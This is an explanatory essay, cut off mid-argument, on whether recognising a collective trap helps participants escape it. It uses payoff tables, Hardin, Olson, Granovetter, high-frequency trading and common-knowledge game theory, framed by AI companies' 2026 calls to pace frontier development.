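# Can awareness of a race or collective trap help its participants escape it?

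## What a collective trap is, and what it means to be aware of one

A collective trap is a situation in which every participant would prefer a different outcome but none can reach it alone. In an arms race, the usual example, two states spend heavily on weapons even though each would prefer that neither did, because neither dares to stop first. Overgrazed pastures and bank runs can have a similar structure.

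Participants can often describe such a trap accurately and remain in it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that AI capabilities might soon grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI, one of the signatories, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a classic prisoner's dilemma. In it, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls pacing (slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up) "in everyone's interest". In the statement, the signatories asked the US government to support an international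 effort to develop the tools for slowing everybody, but did not propose that any one company stop.

So these people had a diagnosis. Whether a diagnosis helps depends on the kind of trap and on what exactly the participants know.

### Equilibrium, race and trap

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central concept is the equilibrium (or Nash equilibrium), a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be good for everyone, as when all drivers in a country keep to the same side of the road. A collective trap is an equilibrium that is worse for every participant than another outcome they could reach together.

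The word "every" matters because an arms race is not a collective trap if one state expects to win and prefers that prospect to joint restraint, even if the other state is miserable. A race is a contest in which participants benefit from getting ahead and caution slows them down. Many races are not traps, and traps can also arise without a race.

Two nicknames for collective traps, "multipolar traps" and "Moloch", spread from the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). "Multipolar" is a term from international relations for a world with more than two centres of power. *Moloch's bargain*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, traces the name "Moloch" back through Alexander to the second part of Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", and from there to a god in the Hebrew Bible whose worshippers reputedly sacrificed children. Alexander grants that nobody literally blames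 a demon for the world's troubles, but he finds the image powerful because imagining that the system has a will makes it obvious how far it is from having one.

Alexander's traps are competitions in which a participant can do better by sacrificing something else it values. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and those who refuse drop out. Once everyone left has made it, their relative positions are about the same as before, but all of them are worse off. This adds to the definition above, because a participant who sees the trap and acts on that insight may drop out of the competition. Alexander also imagines a country whose citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and must unite to kill anyone who disobeys, speaks against the rules or fails to enforce them. Every citizen hates the system but has a good reason to comply.

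### One payoff, two games

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to restrain themselves or race, without seeing the other's decision. Each payoff is how much a rival values an outcome, counting everything, including money, safety and conscience. If both restrain themselves, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, the one that restrains itself gets 0, and we can set the other's payoff at 5. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

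| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

In a simple race, two participants, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same reasoning applies to B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 4 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both prefer holding back together to racing together. The result holds for any number of participants. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that everyone racing is the only equilibrium when those two conditions hold.

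Now lower the 5 to a 3 and leave everything else alone.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A still does better by racing if B races, but now does better by restraining, 4 to 3, if B restrains. Joint racing remains an equilibrium, and a trap, but joint restraint is now an equilibrium too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a name that Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, traces to a 1967 paper by the economist Amartya Sen. Skyrms prefers "stag hunt", after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, while any one can leave to chase a hare.

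A's best choice depends on the probability *p* that A assigns to B restraining. Restraint gives A an average of 4*p*, while racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint therefore does at least as well when *p* is at least 2/3. At even odds, A expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so uncertainty about B is enough to make A race. Skyrms gets the same result with slightly different numbers (4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare, 0 for hunting stag alone). A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare will chase the hare.

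In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives A an expected payoff of 4*p* for restraint and 2 + 3*p* for racing. Restraint would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. A would therefore race even if it were certain that B would restrain.

Changing one payoff therefore changes how awareness could help. In the assurance game, news that raises each rival's confidence that the other will cooperate above 2/3 can be enough to get both of them out. In the prisoner's dilemma, that confidence makes no difference, and awareness would have to change the payoffs or the rules. Repeated play, for instance, can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

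The 2/3 threshold depends on the payoffs. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, argued that cooperation becomes more likely when being exploited does little harm, when exploiting others gains little, and when mutual cooperation is very good or mutual hostility very bad. In the assurance table, for example, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/2 if restraining alone had a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Skyrms, following David Hume, points out that trust is harder to achieve in larger groups if everyone has to cooperate for anyone to benefit. With three rivals who decide independently, A needs about 87 per cent confidence in each of them to be two-thirds sure that all three will cooperate.

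Real situations do not come with stated payoffs, so one situation can fit several games. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to match entries in a catalogue of AI risks to six standard games, in order to build test scenarios for AI models. Of 1,612 entries, 604 involved real strategic interaction between several parties, and each of those fitted three games on average. The matching was deliberately generous, so the average probably overstates the ambiguity. Still, the same two companies could plausibly face both a race for capability, which the paper associates with the prisoner's dilemma, and a choice about adopting safe practices, which it associates with the stag hunt.

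### Aware of what?

"They know they are in a trap" can mean at least four things, and arguments about awareness go wrong when people slide between them.

A participant may know the danger. A company can learn that its product is hazardous without thinking about its competitors. This knowledge can change the payoffs, because payoffs reflect what participants care about and expect. Suppose both rivals in the prisoner's dilemma above discover a hazard that lowers each one's payoff by 2 whenever either of them races. Joint restraint still yields 4, but racing alone now yields 3, joint racing yields 0, and restraining alone yields −2. This is now an assurance game, and the threshold is again 2/3.

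But suppose only A makes the discovery. B still prefers to race whatever A does. A expects this and races too, because racing gives it 0 and restraining alone gives it −2. Both race, so a discovery by only one rival can leave the outcome unchanged. Dasdan gives a counterexample of this kind, in which racing is always the better choice for only one of two players, yet joint racing is the only equilibrium and both would prefer joint restraint.

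A participant who knows the structure of the game, by contrast, understands why everyone races, itself included, and sees that everyone would gain from stopping together. Dasdan treats this knowledge as a separate assumption, because a trap can exist without anyone noticing it and can persist after everyone has. In Hume's example, as retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), two farmers have corn that ripens at different times, and each needs the other's help to bring in a full harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens later correctly predicts that if she helps first, her neighbour won't return the favour, because he will have nothing left to gain from her. So she doesn't help, and both lose part of their crop even though neither has misunderstood the situation.

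Jervis makes a parallel claim about states. No higher authority enforces agreements between them, so cooperating can bring disaster if the others do not reciprocate. Because states know this, they act in ways that leave all of them worse off, even when all of them would happily keep things as they are. An account of Jervis's work in the NonZero Newsletter explains that even a clear view of the other side's peaceful intentions may not solve the problem, because governments change, and a state that reads its neighbour correctly today cannot be sure what the neighbour's government will intend in ten years.

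Awareness can also involve what participants know about one another's knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone knows it, whether or not they know that the others do. The encyclopedia gives the example of a class in which every student has heard that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who has heard. In Alexander's country of electric shocks, every citizen hates the rules, but complaining about them is punishable by death, so citizens have no safe way to find out how many others feel the same.

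If one student says aloud that the instructor will be late, the fact becomes common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Telling people what they already know can change what they do, as the encyclopedia's barbecue puzzle shows. Two diners have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until anyone who is messy has wiped her face. Both diners already knew that somebody was messy. At the first ring, neither moves. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other diner would have seen no sauce and would have wiped her face at the first ring. At the second ring, both wipe their faces.

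John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the July statement because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". It may well do so. A public statement can make it common knowledge that the signatories see a danger and feel unable to stop alone. But it doesn't follow that anyone will hold back, and the 2/3 in the assurance game is a probability about what others will do. A rival could be fully convinced that everyone wants out and still doubt that anyone will act. Skyrms admits that standard game theory is of little use here. For hare hunters to become stag hunters, each must change her beliefs about what the others will do, and the theory doesn't explain how or why that would happen.

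The psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed the experiments on social dilemmas available in 1980. In Dasdan's summary, Dawes concluded that people cooperate more when they both understand the dilemma and have reason to trust that others will not defect.

### What would count as an escape

"Escape" is also ambiguous. In its weakest sense, it means a change in stated intention. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Ben Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. This was a striking change in what they said they wanted, since they rarely agree, but endorsing a slower pace does not commit any of them to it.

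A change of conduct is harder to get. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, wrote that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models, and that the race to the bottom is one thing that makes the risks more acute. In his three-step plan, Anthropic commits by itself only to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its work. Limits on the pace of progress come in the steps that require other companies and governments to join. The access would help others check a slowdown, but it would not itself slow progress. The full headline of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) includes the caveat "Putting it into practice is harder." In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin argues that the companies' competing incentives could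 make a slowdown unlikely despite the shared alarm.

Participants can change their behaviour without getting the outcome they wanted. A rival that restrains itself alone has changed its behaviour, but its reward in both tables is 0. Joint restraint does not guarantee the 4 either, which stands for whatever the participants hoped restraint would bring. Amodei concedes this when he writes that companies must use any time they gain wisely. A change in behaviour may also have a cause other than awareness. A company might admit that it is in a race and then slow down only because it ran short of money or chips.

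People hold roughly four positions on whether awareness helps, and a person could consistently hold different ones about different games. Some think that recognising a trap changes nothing, because the payoffs that made racing sensible remain. Others think that shared recognition can be enough, at least where the participants already prefer joint restraint and lack only confidence in one another. A third group thinks awareness is useful only when it moves people to build institutions, meaning rules, inspections and penalties that change the payoffs. A fourth group fears that awareness can make a race worse, because a rival who learns that it is in a race may conclude that the others won't stop and that it should speed up.

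## The case that recognising a trap leaves it in place

People who think that recognising a trap changes nothing argue that the participants may understand their position perfectly well, but that this understanding gives none of them a reason to behave differently. The best-known version of the argument uses the example of cattle grazing on shared land.

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Hardin (1968) asked readers to picture a pasture open to everyone, an example he took from lectures the economist William Forster Lloyd gave at Oxford in the 1830s. Once the pasture holds as many cattle as it can feed, one more animal leaves less grass for all the others. But the herdsman who adds it keeps everything the animal earns and bears only a small share of the damage, so he gains overall. Every other herdsman can make the same calculation, and together they ruin the pasture.

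Hardin's argument doesn't depend on the herdsmen being ignorant. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Tragedy of the Commons*, he wrote that even herdsmen who understand the long-run consequences "generally are powerless to prevent such damage" without some way of coercing each individual. A herdsman who sees the ruin coming and doesn't add another cow loses what it would have earned, and the others ruin the pasture anyway.

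The economist Mancur Olson reached a similar conclusion three years before Hardin by thinking about trade unions and lobbies. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) attacked the common assumption that rational people with a shared interest will act together to further it. When a group achieves a common goal, it cannot feasibly keep members who did nothing to help from enjoying the result. In a large group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference. Olson argued that self-interested members would therefore leave the work to others, even if every member agreed on the goal and how to reach it.

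In one of his examples, the firms in a competitive industry would all earn more if they all produced less, because the price would rise. If one firm foresees that everyone's extra output will drive the price down and cuts its own production, the price still falls just as far. The firm then has less to sell, so it earns less than if it had ignored its forecast.

Olson argued from taxation that strong feeling does not solve the problem. He wrote that no major state in modern history has managed to support itself on voluntary contributions, even though states can draw on patriotism, ideology and a common culture, and nearly everyone benefits from law and order. This is good evidence about groups of millions but much weaker evidence about a handful of companies whose managers all know one another, and Olson treated small groups separately.

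### Ten developers who all understand

Suppose ten AI developers each choose whether to restrain themselves or race. A developer that restrains itself loses 3 points but makes the world safer, which is worth 1 point to each of the ten, itself included. If only one developer restrains itself, it gets 1 − 3, or −2. If all ten do, each gets 10 − 3, or 7. If nine do and the tenth races, the tenth gains 1 point from each of the others and loses nothing, so it gets 9.

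| Other developers who restrain | Payoff from restraining | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 |

Racing is better by 2 in every row, because a developer that restrains itself loses 3 and gets back only 1. So all ten race and get nothing, when each could have had 7 if all had restrained themselves. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with ten players, so confidence in the others does not help. Studying the table together does not help either, because it does not change the payoffs. Even if all ten restrained themselves, the first to race would gain 2, and each of the other nine would lose 1.

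One obvious remedy is a pledge that takes effect only if all ten developers sign. Each would then be choosing between 7 and 0, and ought to sign. A friendly critic put a similar idea to Olson, who was not persuaded. If the pledge can take effect without one of the members, that member will hope the others go ahead without it. If the pledge needs everybody, any member can refuse to sign until the others offer it more. In the example, the last developer to sign could deprive the other nine of 63 between them, and could demand a good part of that for its signature. All ten can try this, so Olson saw no likelihood of a deal. This step is weaker than the rest of his argument. The table shows that racing always has the higher payoff, but the objection to the pledge rests on a prediction that bargaining will fail, and bargaining sometimes succeeds.

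The example also assumes that the ten developers have equal stakes. If one were so exposed to the danger that its own restraint was worth 4 to it, it would restrain itself, giving up 3, without waiting for the others. The other nine would then benefit without restraining themselves. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". He noticed that in small groups the members with the most at stake tend to do more than their share, and he called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

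### When most of them change their minds

The argument so far assumes that every developer acts in its own interest. But people who recognise a trap sometimes act against their interests, out of conscience or alarm, and Hardin made a separate argument about them.

In 1968 Hardin made this argument about population growth, under the heading "Conscience Is Self-Eliminating". Some people will heed a plea to have fewer children, and those who ignore it will have more children than those who heed it. If children tend to take after their parents in this respect, through genes or upbringing, each generation contains fewer people who would listen. He thought the same would happen wherever a society relies on conscience to restrain people who are exploiting a commons.

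In the encyclopedia entry, he described a faster process that doesn't depend on inheritance. A single "nonangel" among the angels takes more than his share and prospers. Some of the angels notice they are losing out and start taking more than their share too.

"Meditations on Moloch" extends this reasoning to competition in general. Alexander imagines rats on an island with plenty of food and time to make art. Their numbers grow until food is short. A sect that gives up art to spend more time foraging then loses slightly fewer members in each generation, and eventually no artists remain. This happens even if every rat values art, because competition removes whatever does not help a rat to compete.

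Awareness does not help the rats either. Some rat scientists work out that the island's nuts will soon be gone, and a few sects eat fewer nuts, but greedier sects outcompete them. Sects that campaign for a solution also lose ground to rats that do not campaign. In the essay's business version, a garment manufacturer would like to pay his workers more, and perhaps many of his rivals would too, but any of them who does it without a guarantee that the others will do the same will go bankrupt.

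The example of the ten developers shows how this differs from the argument about incentives. Suppose nine of them become convinced that they must restrain themselves whatever the consequences, and never waver. The tenth, which does not restrain itself, gets 9 in each round and the others get 6. If the developers reinvest what they earn, so that each one's size grows in proportion to its payoff, the tenth grows by 50 per cent relative to each rival in every round. Starting with a tenth of the industry, it has more than half after six rounds.

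Selection can favour racing even where there is no trap. Suppose a developer that restrains itself still loses 3, but its restraint now gives each of the ten developers 4 instead of 1. Every developer then gains by restraining itself, whatever the others do. But one that raced anyway, through stubbornness or a mistake, would get the same benefits as its rivals without losing the 3. It would finish each round ahead of them, so racing would spread if survival depended on being ahead.

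Whether it does depend on that is an empirical question, and the evidence from Hardin's own example has gone against him. World fertility has roughly halved since 1968, in most countries without coercion, as many children of large families came to want small ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote *Moloch Hasn't Won* in reply to Alexander, makes a broader objection in its sequel, *Perfect Competition*. He accepts that perfect competition would destroy everything except the ability to compete, but argues that real competition must be imperfect because plenty of other things survive. Alexander agrees that surplus resources, physical limits and coordination, among other things, have held the process back, but he worries that technology will weaken them.

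The selection argument is therefore incomplete without a timescale. The nine restrained developers still get 6 each, compared with nothing when everyone raced. They could tolerate a shrinking share for years if they had patient owners and savings, but not if their investors moved money every few months to whoever was ahead.

### A race with published measurements

Stock trading involves a real race, unlike the illustrations with pastures and rats. Economists have measured it in detail, and regulators have known about it for more than a decade.

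When the price of a contract on the S&P 500 share index jumps in Chicago, shares in funds that track the same index are briefly still for sale in New York at the old price. The firms that made those offers rush to cancel them, while other firms rush to buy first. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage. Most exchanges process messages one at a time in order of arrival, a system known as the continuous limit order book. So even if every firm learns the news at the same instant, the firm whose message arrives first takes the whole prize.

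Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, showed that this rule makes firms spend heavily on speed for no useful purpose. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, recounts that private investors completed a $300 million cable between Chicago and New York in 2010. It saved about three milliseconds on the round trip, and microwave links soon overtook it. Between 2005 and 2011, the time a typical chance to profit from a price gap between Chicago futures and the matching New York fund lasted fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit on each one hardly changed. The firms would all be better off if none of them bought the extra speed, but each does better by buying it. Budish and colleagues told a US regulator in 2013 that this was a prisoner's dilemma built into the design of the market.

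They also proposed a way out, in which an exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them together at a single price. Arriving a millionth of a second before a rival would then almost never matter, and firms would have to compete on price.

For some years nobody knew how much the race cost overall, because ordinary market data don't record the losers' failed attempts. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015, which included failed attempts to buy or cancel. Each share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, averaged 537 races a day. The winner typically beat the next firm by five to ten millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up roughly a fifth of all trading. Aquilina and colleagues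 estimated that about $5 billion a year was at stake in the world's stock markets, and calculated that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17 per cent. Britain's financial regulator had supplied the data, and published the first version of these estimates in January 2020.

Very little has changed since. In 2014 Mary Jo White, then head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said she was wary of prescribing a trading speed but open to competitive solutions, and gave frequent batch auctions, the remedy just described, as an example. Six years later all 13 US stock exchanges still used the continuous order book, according to *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2020). In the published version, Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) report a fair amount of related experimentation, but no large established exchange had embraced the new design, and firms now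 measure some races in billionths of a second.

This seems to support the pessimists, though the race persists for a somewhat different reason than Hardin or Olson would lead us to expect. The trading firms are in the trap, but the exchanges make the rules, and they profit from the race by selling fast data feeds and space for computers next to their own. Budish, Lee and Shim estimate that US exchanges earned between $675 million and $790 million from selling speed in 2015, and perhaps twice that by 2022. The exchanges earn about a hundredth of a cent per share on each side of a trade from trading itself.

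Their model explains why no exchange switches to batch auctions. An exchange that switched alone would win business and make money, but rivals could copy it. Competition would then wipe out the profits, and no exchange would have any speed left to sell, so all of them would be worse off than they are today. The exchanges are thus in a prisoner's dilemma of their own, in which "cooperation" means keeping the flawed design. Because they compete in the same market year after year, the prospect of imitation is enough to stop any of them from moving first.

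The investors who pay for this race are an example of Olson's large group. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost at about 0.005 per cent of the value traded, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade, so hardly any investors will organise a campaign against it. Some trading firms may not want the race to end either. Six of them accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins, and batch auctions would remove the prize as well as the spending. High-frequency trading therefore shows that a public, well-measured diagnosis and a plausible cure can go unused for years. It does not show what would happen if everyone who understood the trap wanted to leave it and could rewrite the rules.

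### What the argument takes for granted

The table for the ten developers assumes fixed payoffs, which is questionable because learning about a danger can change them, as it did for the two rivals who both discovered a hazard. If the danger lowered the developers' payoff from racing by more than 2, restraint would become the better choice. Some traps also depend almost entirely on beliefs. In Alexander's country of compulsory electric shocks, citizens obey only because they expect the others to punish them. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, points out that family and friends who knew that they all hated the rule could stop enforcing it. Such a discovery would not help the herdsmen, because an extra cow benefits its owner whatever the herdsmen believe about each other.

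Olson mostly kept this assumption. He allowed that a group of altruists might act in its common interest, but thought this possibility usually had no practical importance. Hardin relaxed the assumption for small communities, such as Hutterite colonies, whose members share their property and work for religious reasons. He observed that shame keeps people contributing in colonies of fewer than about 150 members, but that in larger ones they begin to do less and ask for more.

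The table also describes a single decision, whereas rivals usually meet again. Suppose each developer holds back for as long as all the others do, and races for ever once any of them has raced. A developer that races first then gains 2 immediately but loses 7 in every later round. Restraint is the better choice if the chance of a further round is always at least two in nine, or about 22 per cent. That threshold is low, but it assumes that the developers can see what the others are doing and that no single round decides the whole contest. Repetition does not guarantee restraint, since racing for ever remains an equilibrium, and among the stock exchanges repetition keeps the bad design in place.

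Olson relaxed this assumption. He firmly predicted failure only for groups so large that nobody notices whether a given member contributes. Where members do notice, they can react, and he judged that such a group may or may not get what it wants. Ten developers who watch each other closely would fall into this class. In a footnote he added that a group can publicise who has contributed, so that the effort does not collapse because members lack that information. Knowing what other members are doing helps in this case, but that is different from knowing that one is in a trap.

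Finally, the participants in the table cannot change the rules, but neither Olson nor Hardin was pessimistic about changing them in practice. Olson thought that large groups could act if they had "selective incentives", meaning penalties for members who do not contribute or rewards reserved for those who do. Compulsory union membership is one example. Hardin called for "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", including taxes that make it cheaper for a factory to treat its waste than to dump it. *The Tragedy of the 'Tragedy of the Commons'* criticises writers who borrow Hardin's title to suggest looming catastrophe and overlook how much of his essay complicates that message. Hardin took some of the blame, writing in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (1998) that his "weightiest mistake" had been to leave out the word "unmanaged". A managed commons might work or fail, depending on the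 details, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented many that had worked.

Mutual coercion requires a rule, and Olson saw that getting the rule is itself a collective good. Producers who want the government to prop up their prices must first pay for a lobby, and each would rather let the others pay. The original problem therefore recurs, but perhaps in a milder form. A herdsman who gives up a cow has no assurance that anyone else will, whereas one who votes for a limit on cows gives up nothing unless the limit also binds his neighbours. Hardin's example was bank robbery. He might like to rob banks, he wrote, but he was unwilling to let everyone else do it, and most people feel the same way and support laws against it.

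## The case that shared recognition can be enough

Hardin's herdsmen gain from an extra cow whatever the others do, but many people in collective traps would gladly behave differently if they expected others to do the same. In the assurance game, a rival races only when it is less than two-thirds confident that the other will hold back. Its beliefs keep it in the trap, and they can change overnight without any new law. People who think shared recognition can be enough mostly have traps like this in mind, though a few make the bolder claim that reasoning alone can get people out of a prisoner's dilemma.

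### One person in a hundred

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Granovetter (1978), describes 100 people milling around in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. Joining gets safer as more people riot, because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter, but people differ in how much they want to riot and how much they fear arrest. In the example, one person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

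If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The two crowds are almost identical, but only the original one riots. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would surely describe the original crowd as radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

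In general, if a share *r* of the crowd is rioting now, the share rioting at the next step is *F*(*r*), the proportion of people whose thresholds are no higher than *r*. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. The average threshold is a poor guide to where that happens. *Threshold Models Revised* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) compares Granovetter's first crowd, whose average threshold is 49.5, with a crowd that is much keener to riot but in which nobody will throw the first rock. If everyone in the keener crowd had a threshold of 1, for example, nobody would riot.

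Granovetter applied the model to strikes, the spread of birth control in Korean villages, and audiences too polite to walk out of a boring lecture. The model shows why we can't infer from people's behaviour that they are content with it. In the crowd that stalls, for example, each of the 100 people would be willing to riot if the other 99 were rioting, but each waits to see others move. If they could all learn one another's thresholds, and each trusted the rest to act on them, they could start together.

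However, this works only for people who have a threshold. Each of the ten developers in the earlier example did better by racing no matter how many of the others held back, so it would have raced even if all of them had.

### Hidden preferences and public ceremonies

People often hide their thresholds. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran calls publicly supporting what one privately dislikes "preference falsification". Someone who opposes a government but fears punishment will applaud it in public. That applause makes the opposition look smaller, which gives the next opponent a reason to applaud too. A regime that most people dislike can survive this way for decades, then fall within weeks when a small event leads a few people to speak out, which makes it safer for others to follow.

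Kuran used this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone, including those who took part. He cited a survey in which about three-quarters of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. His theory fits that surprise well but is hard to test, because nobody can measure private opinion reliably under a dictatorship, and after it falls people have reason to exaggerate how much they always hated it, as Kuran pointed out.

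If a trap persists because people hide their opinions, they may need common knowledge that most of them want to leave. The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies create this common knowledge. At a coronation or a mass rally, everyone hears the message and sees everyone else hearing it. Chwe noted that people often gather in inward-facing circles, where each person can see that the others are paying attention.

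Chwe found a commercial parallel in television advertising. Apple introduced the Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl, to viewers who knew that millions of others were watching. That knowledge mattered because a new kind of computer is worth more to each buyer if many other people buy it. He found that companies selling such products tend to advertise on the most popular programmes and pay more per viewer to do so. Popular programmes may attract advertisers for other reasons, so this evidence is only suggestive. Chinese reformers relied on a similar idea when they persuaded families to pledge together, in public, to renounce footbinding.

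### How close to common knowledge is close enough?

Letters and private calls between rivals rarely create common knowledge in the strict sense. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published the "electronic mail game", in which two players fall just short of common knowledge and never cooperate. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) describes the same problem using two generals camped on separate hills above an enemy.

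If the enemy is unprepared and both generals attack, each gets 1. A general who attacks alone, or attacks a prepared enemy, gets −2. A general who stays put gets 0. A general will therefore attack only if he is at least two-thirds sure that the enemy is unprepared and the other general will attack too. This is the same threshold as in the assurance game.

Only the first general can see whether the enemy is prepared. Suppose that it is prepared one time in ten. If the enemy is unprepared, the first general sends a messenger to say so. The second general sends back a confirmation, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on until a messenger gets lost, as one in every hundred does.

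If the second general hears nothing, either the enemy is prepared or the first messenger got lost. He stays put because the enemy is about 92 per cent likely to be prepared.

Now suppose the first general knows that the enemy is unprepared and sends his message, but gets no reply. Either his message got lost, or it arrived and the reply got lost. A lost message is slightly more likely, at 50.25 per cent, because a reply can get lost only if the message arrived. If the message got lost, the second general has heard nothing and will stay put. The first general therefore thinks there is a less than even chance that the second will attack, so he stays put too.

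Next, suppose the second general receives the message and confirms it, but hears nothing more. It is again slightly more likely than not that his confirmation got lost. If it did, the first general has had no reply and, as we have just seen, will not attack. So the second general does not attack either. The same reasoning applies after any finite number of confirmations, so neither general ever attacks.

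Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real people would behave this way. In his version, computers send the confirmations automatically and each player sees only how many messages their own machine has sent. He thought someone who saw the number 17 on the screen would surely go ahead. The argument also depends on the generals being free to decide after the messages stop, and on each preferring, if only one attacks, that it be the other. Morris and Shin show that generals who could commit in advance to a sensible plan would nearly always succeed.

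Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, weakened common knowledge by replacing "knows" with "believes with probability at least *p*". A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone believes it with at least that probability, everyone believes with at least that probability that everyone does, and so on. Suppose people can coordinate when the facts are common knowledge, and each strictly prefers to do their part when the others do theirs. Then they can also coordinate when the facts are common *p*-belief, provided *p* is high enough (two-thirds is enough for the generals).

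The generals can reach that level by sending fewer messages. Suppose they agree that the first will send one message if the enemy is unprepared, and that the second will not reply. The first general is 99 per cent sure that the message will arrive, so he attacks. If it arrives, the second knows that the first has sent it and will attack, so he attacks too. They succeed 99 times out of 100 when the enemy is unprepared. The confirmations did harm because a general who expected a reply had reason for alarm when none came. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* reaches a similar result with a mediator who informs both players in the same way.

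This is encouraging for anyone hoping to escape a trap by talking, with some qualifications. The single message makes a joint attack possible, but staying put is still an equilibrium, so if each general expects the other to stay put, both will. A long chain of confident beliefs about beliefs may also be weaker than it looks, because a person can be 90 per cent sure of each of two things but only 80 per cent sure of both. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, used this gap to construct cases in which each player is almost always 99 per cent confident at every link of the chain "I believe that you believe that I believe", yet the fact is never common belief even at 51 per cent.

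Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, shows that coordination can break down even among players who meet publicly, if they never all meet together.

The difficulty is much smaller when people need little confidence in each other. Morris and Shin report this for cases where the required confidence is below one-half and the players start from the same estimate of how likely each situation is. In the assurance table, the required confidence would fall to one-third if restraining alone had a payoff of 1.5 instead of 0. Their result implies that if the rivals were then 99 per cent likely to be in that game, this would be common belief at the one-third level at least 98 per cent of the time, however bad their communications were. This is a second reason for Jervis's advice to make exploitation less harmful.

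The difficulty is much greater when people must choose from a continuous range. Morris and Shin imagine the generals in peacetime, trying to meet on a long street that has an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather, but mostly want to be in the same place. One general sees the weather and the other has a forecast that is right 99 per cent of the time. On a dry day, the first allows for the small chance that his friend has gone to the restaurant, and stands slightly towards that end. His friend expects this and moves a little further. Each adjustment leads to another, and in the only stable plans both generals go to the same spot whatever the weather. A rule such as "stop if the alarm sounds" may therefore still work despite small doubts that would make a rule such as "slow down in proportion to the danger"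 fail.

### Can mere talk create the belief?

The first general's message was honest because he had no way to lie in the model. Rivals can lie, and when they tell each other that they will hold back but nothing enforces it, economists call this cheap talk.

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised a serious objection to relying on promises of restraint in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). In the assurance table, suppose A has decided to race. It gets 3 if B restrains itself and 2 if B races, so it wants B to restrain itself. If A has decided to restrain itself, it gets 4 if B does the same and 0 if B races, so it still wants B to restrain itself. A will therefore promise restraint whatever it intends to do, and B learns nothing from the promise. This holds even though each would prefer to keep its promise if it expected the other to do so.

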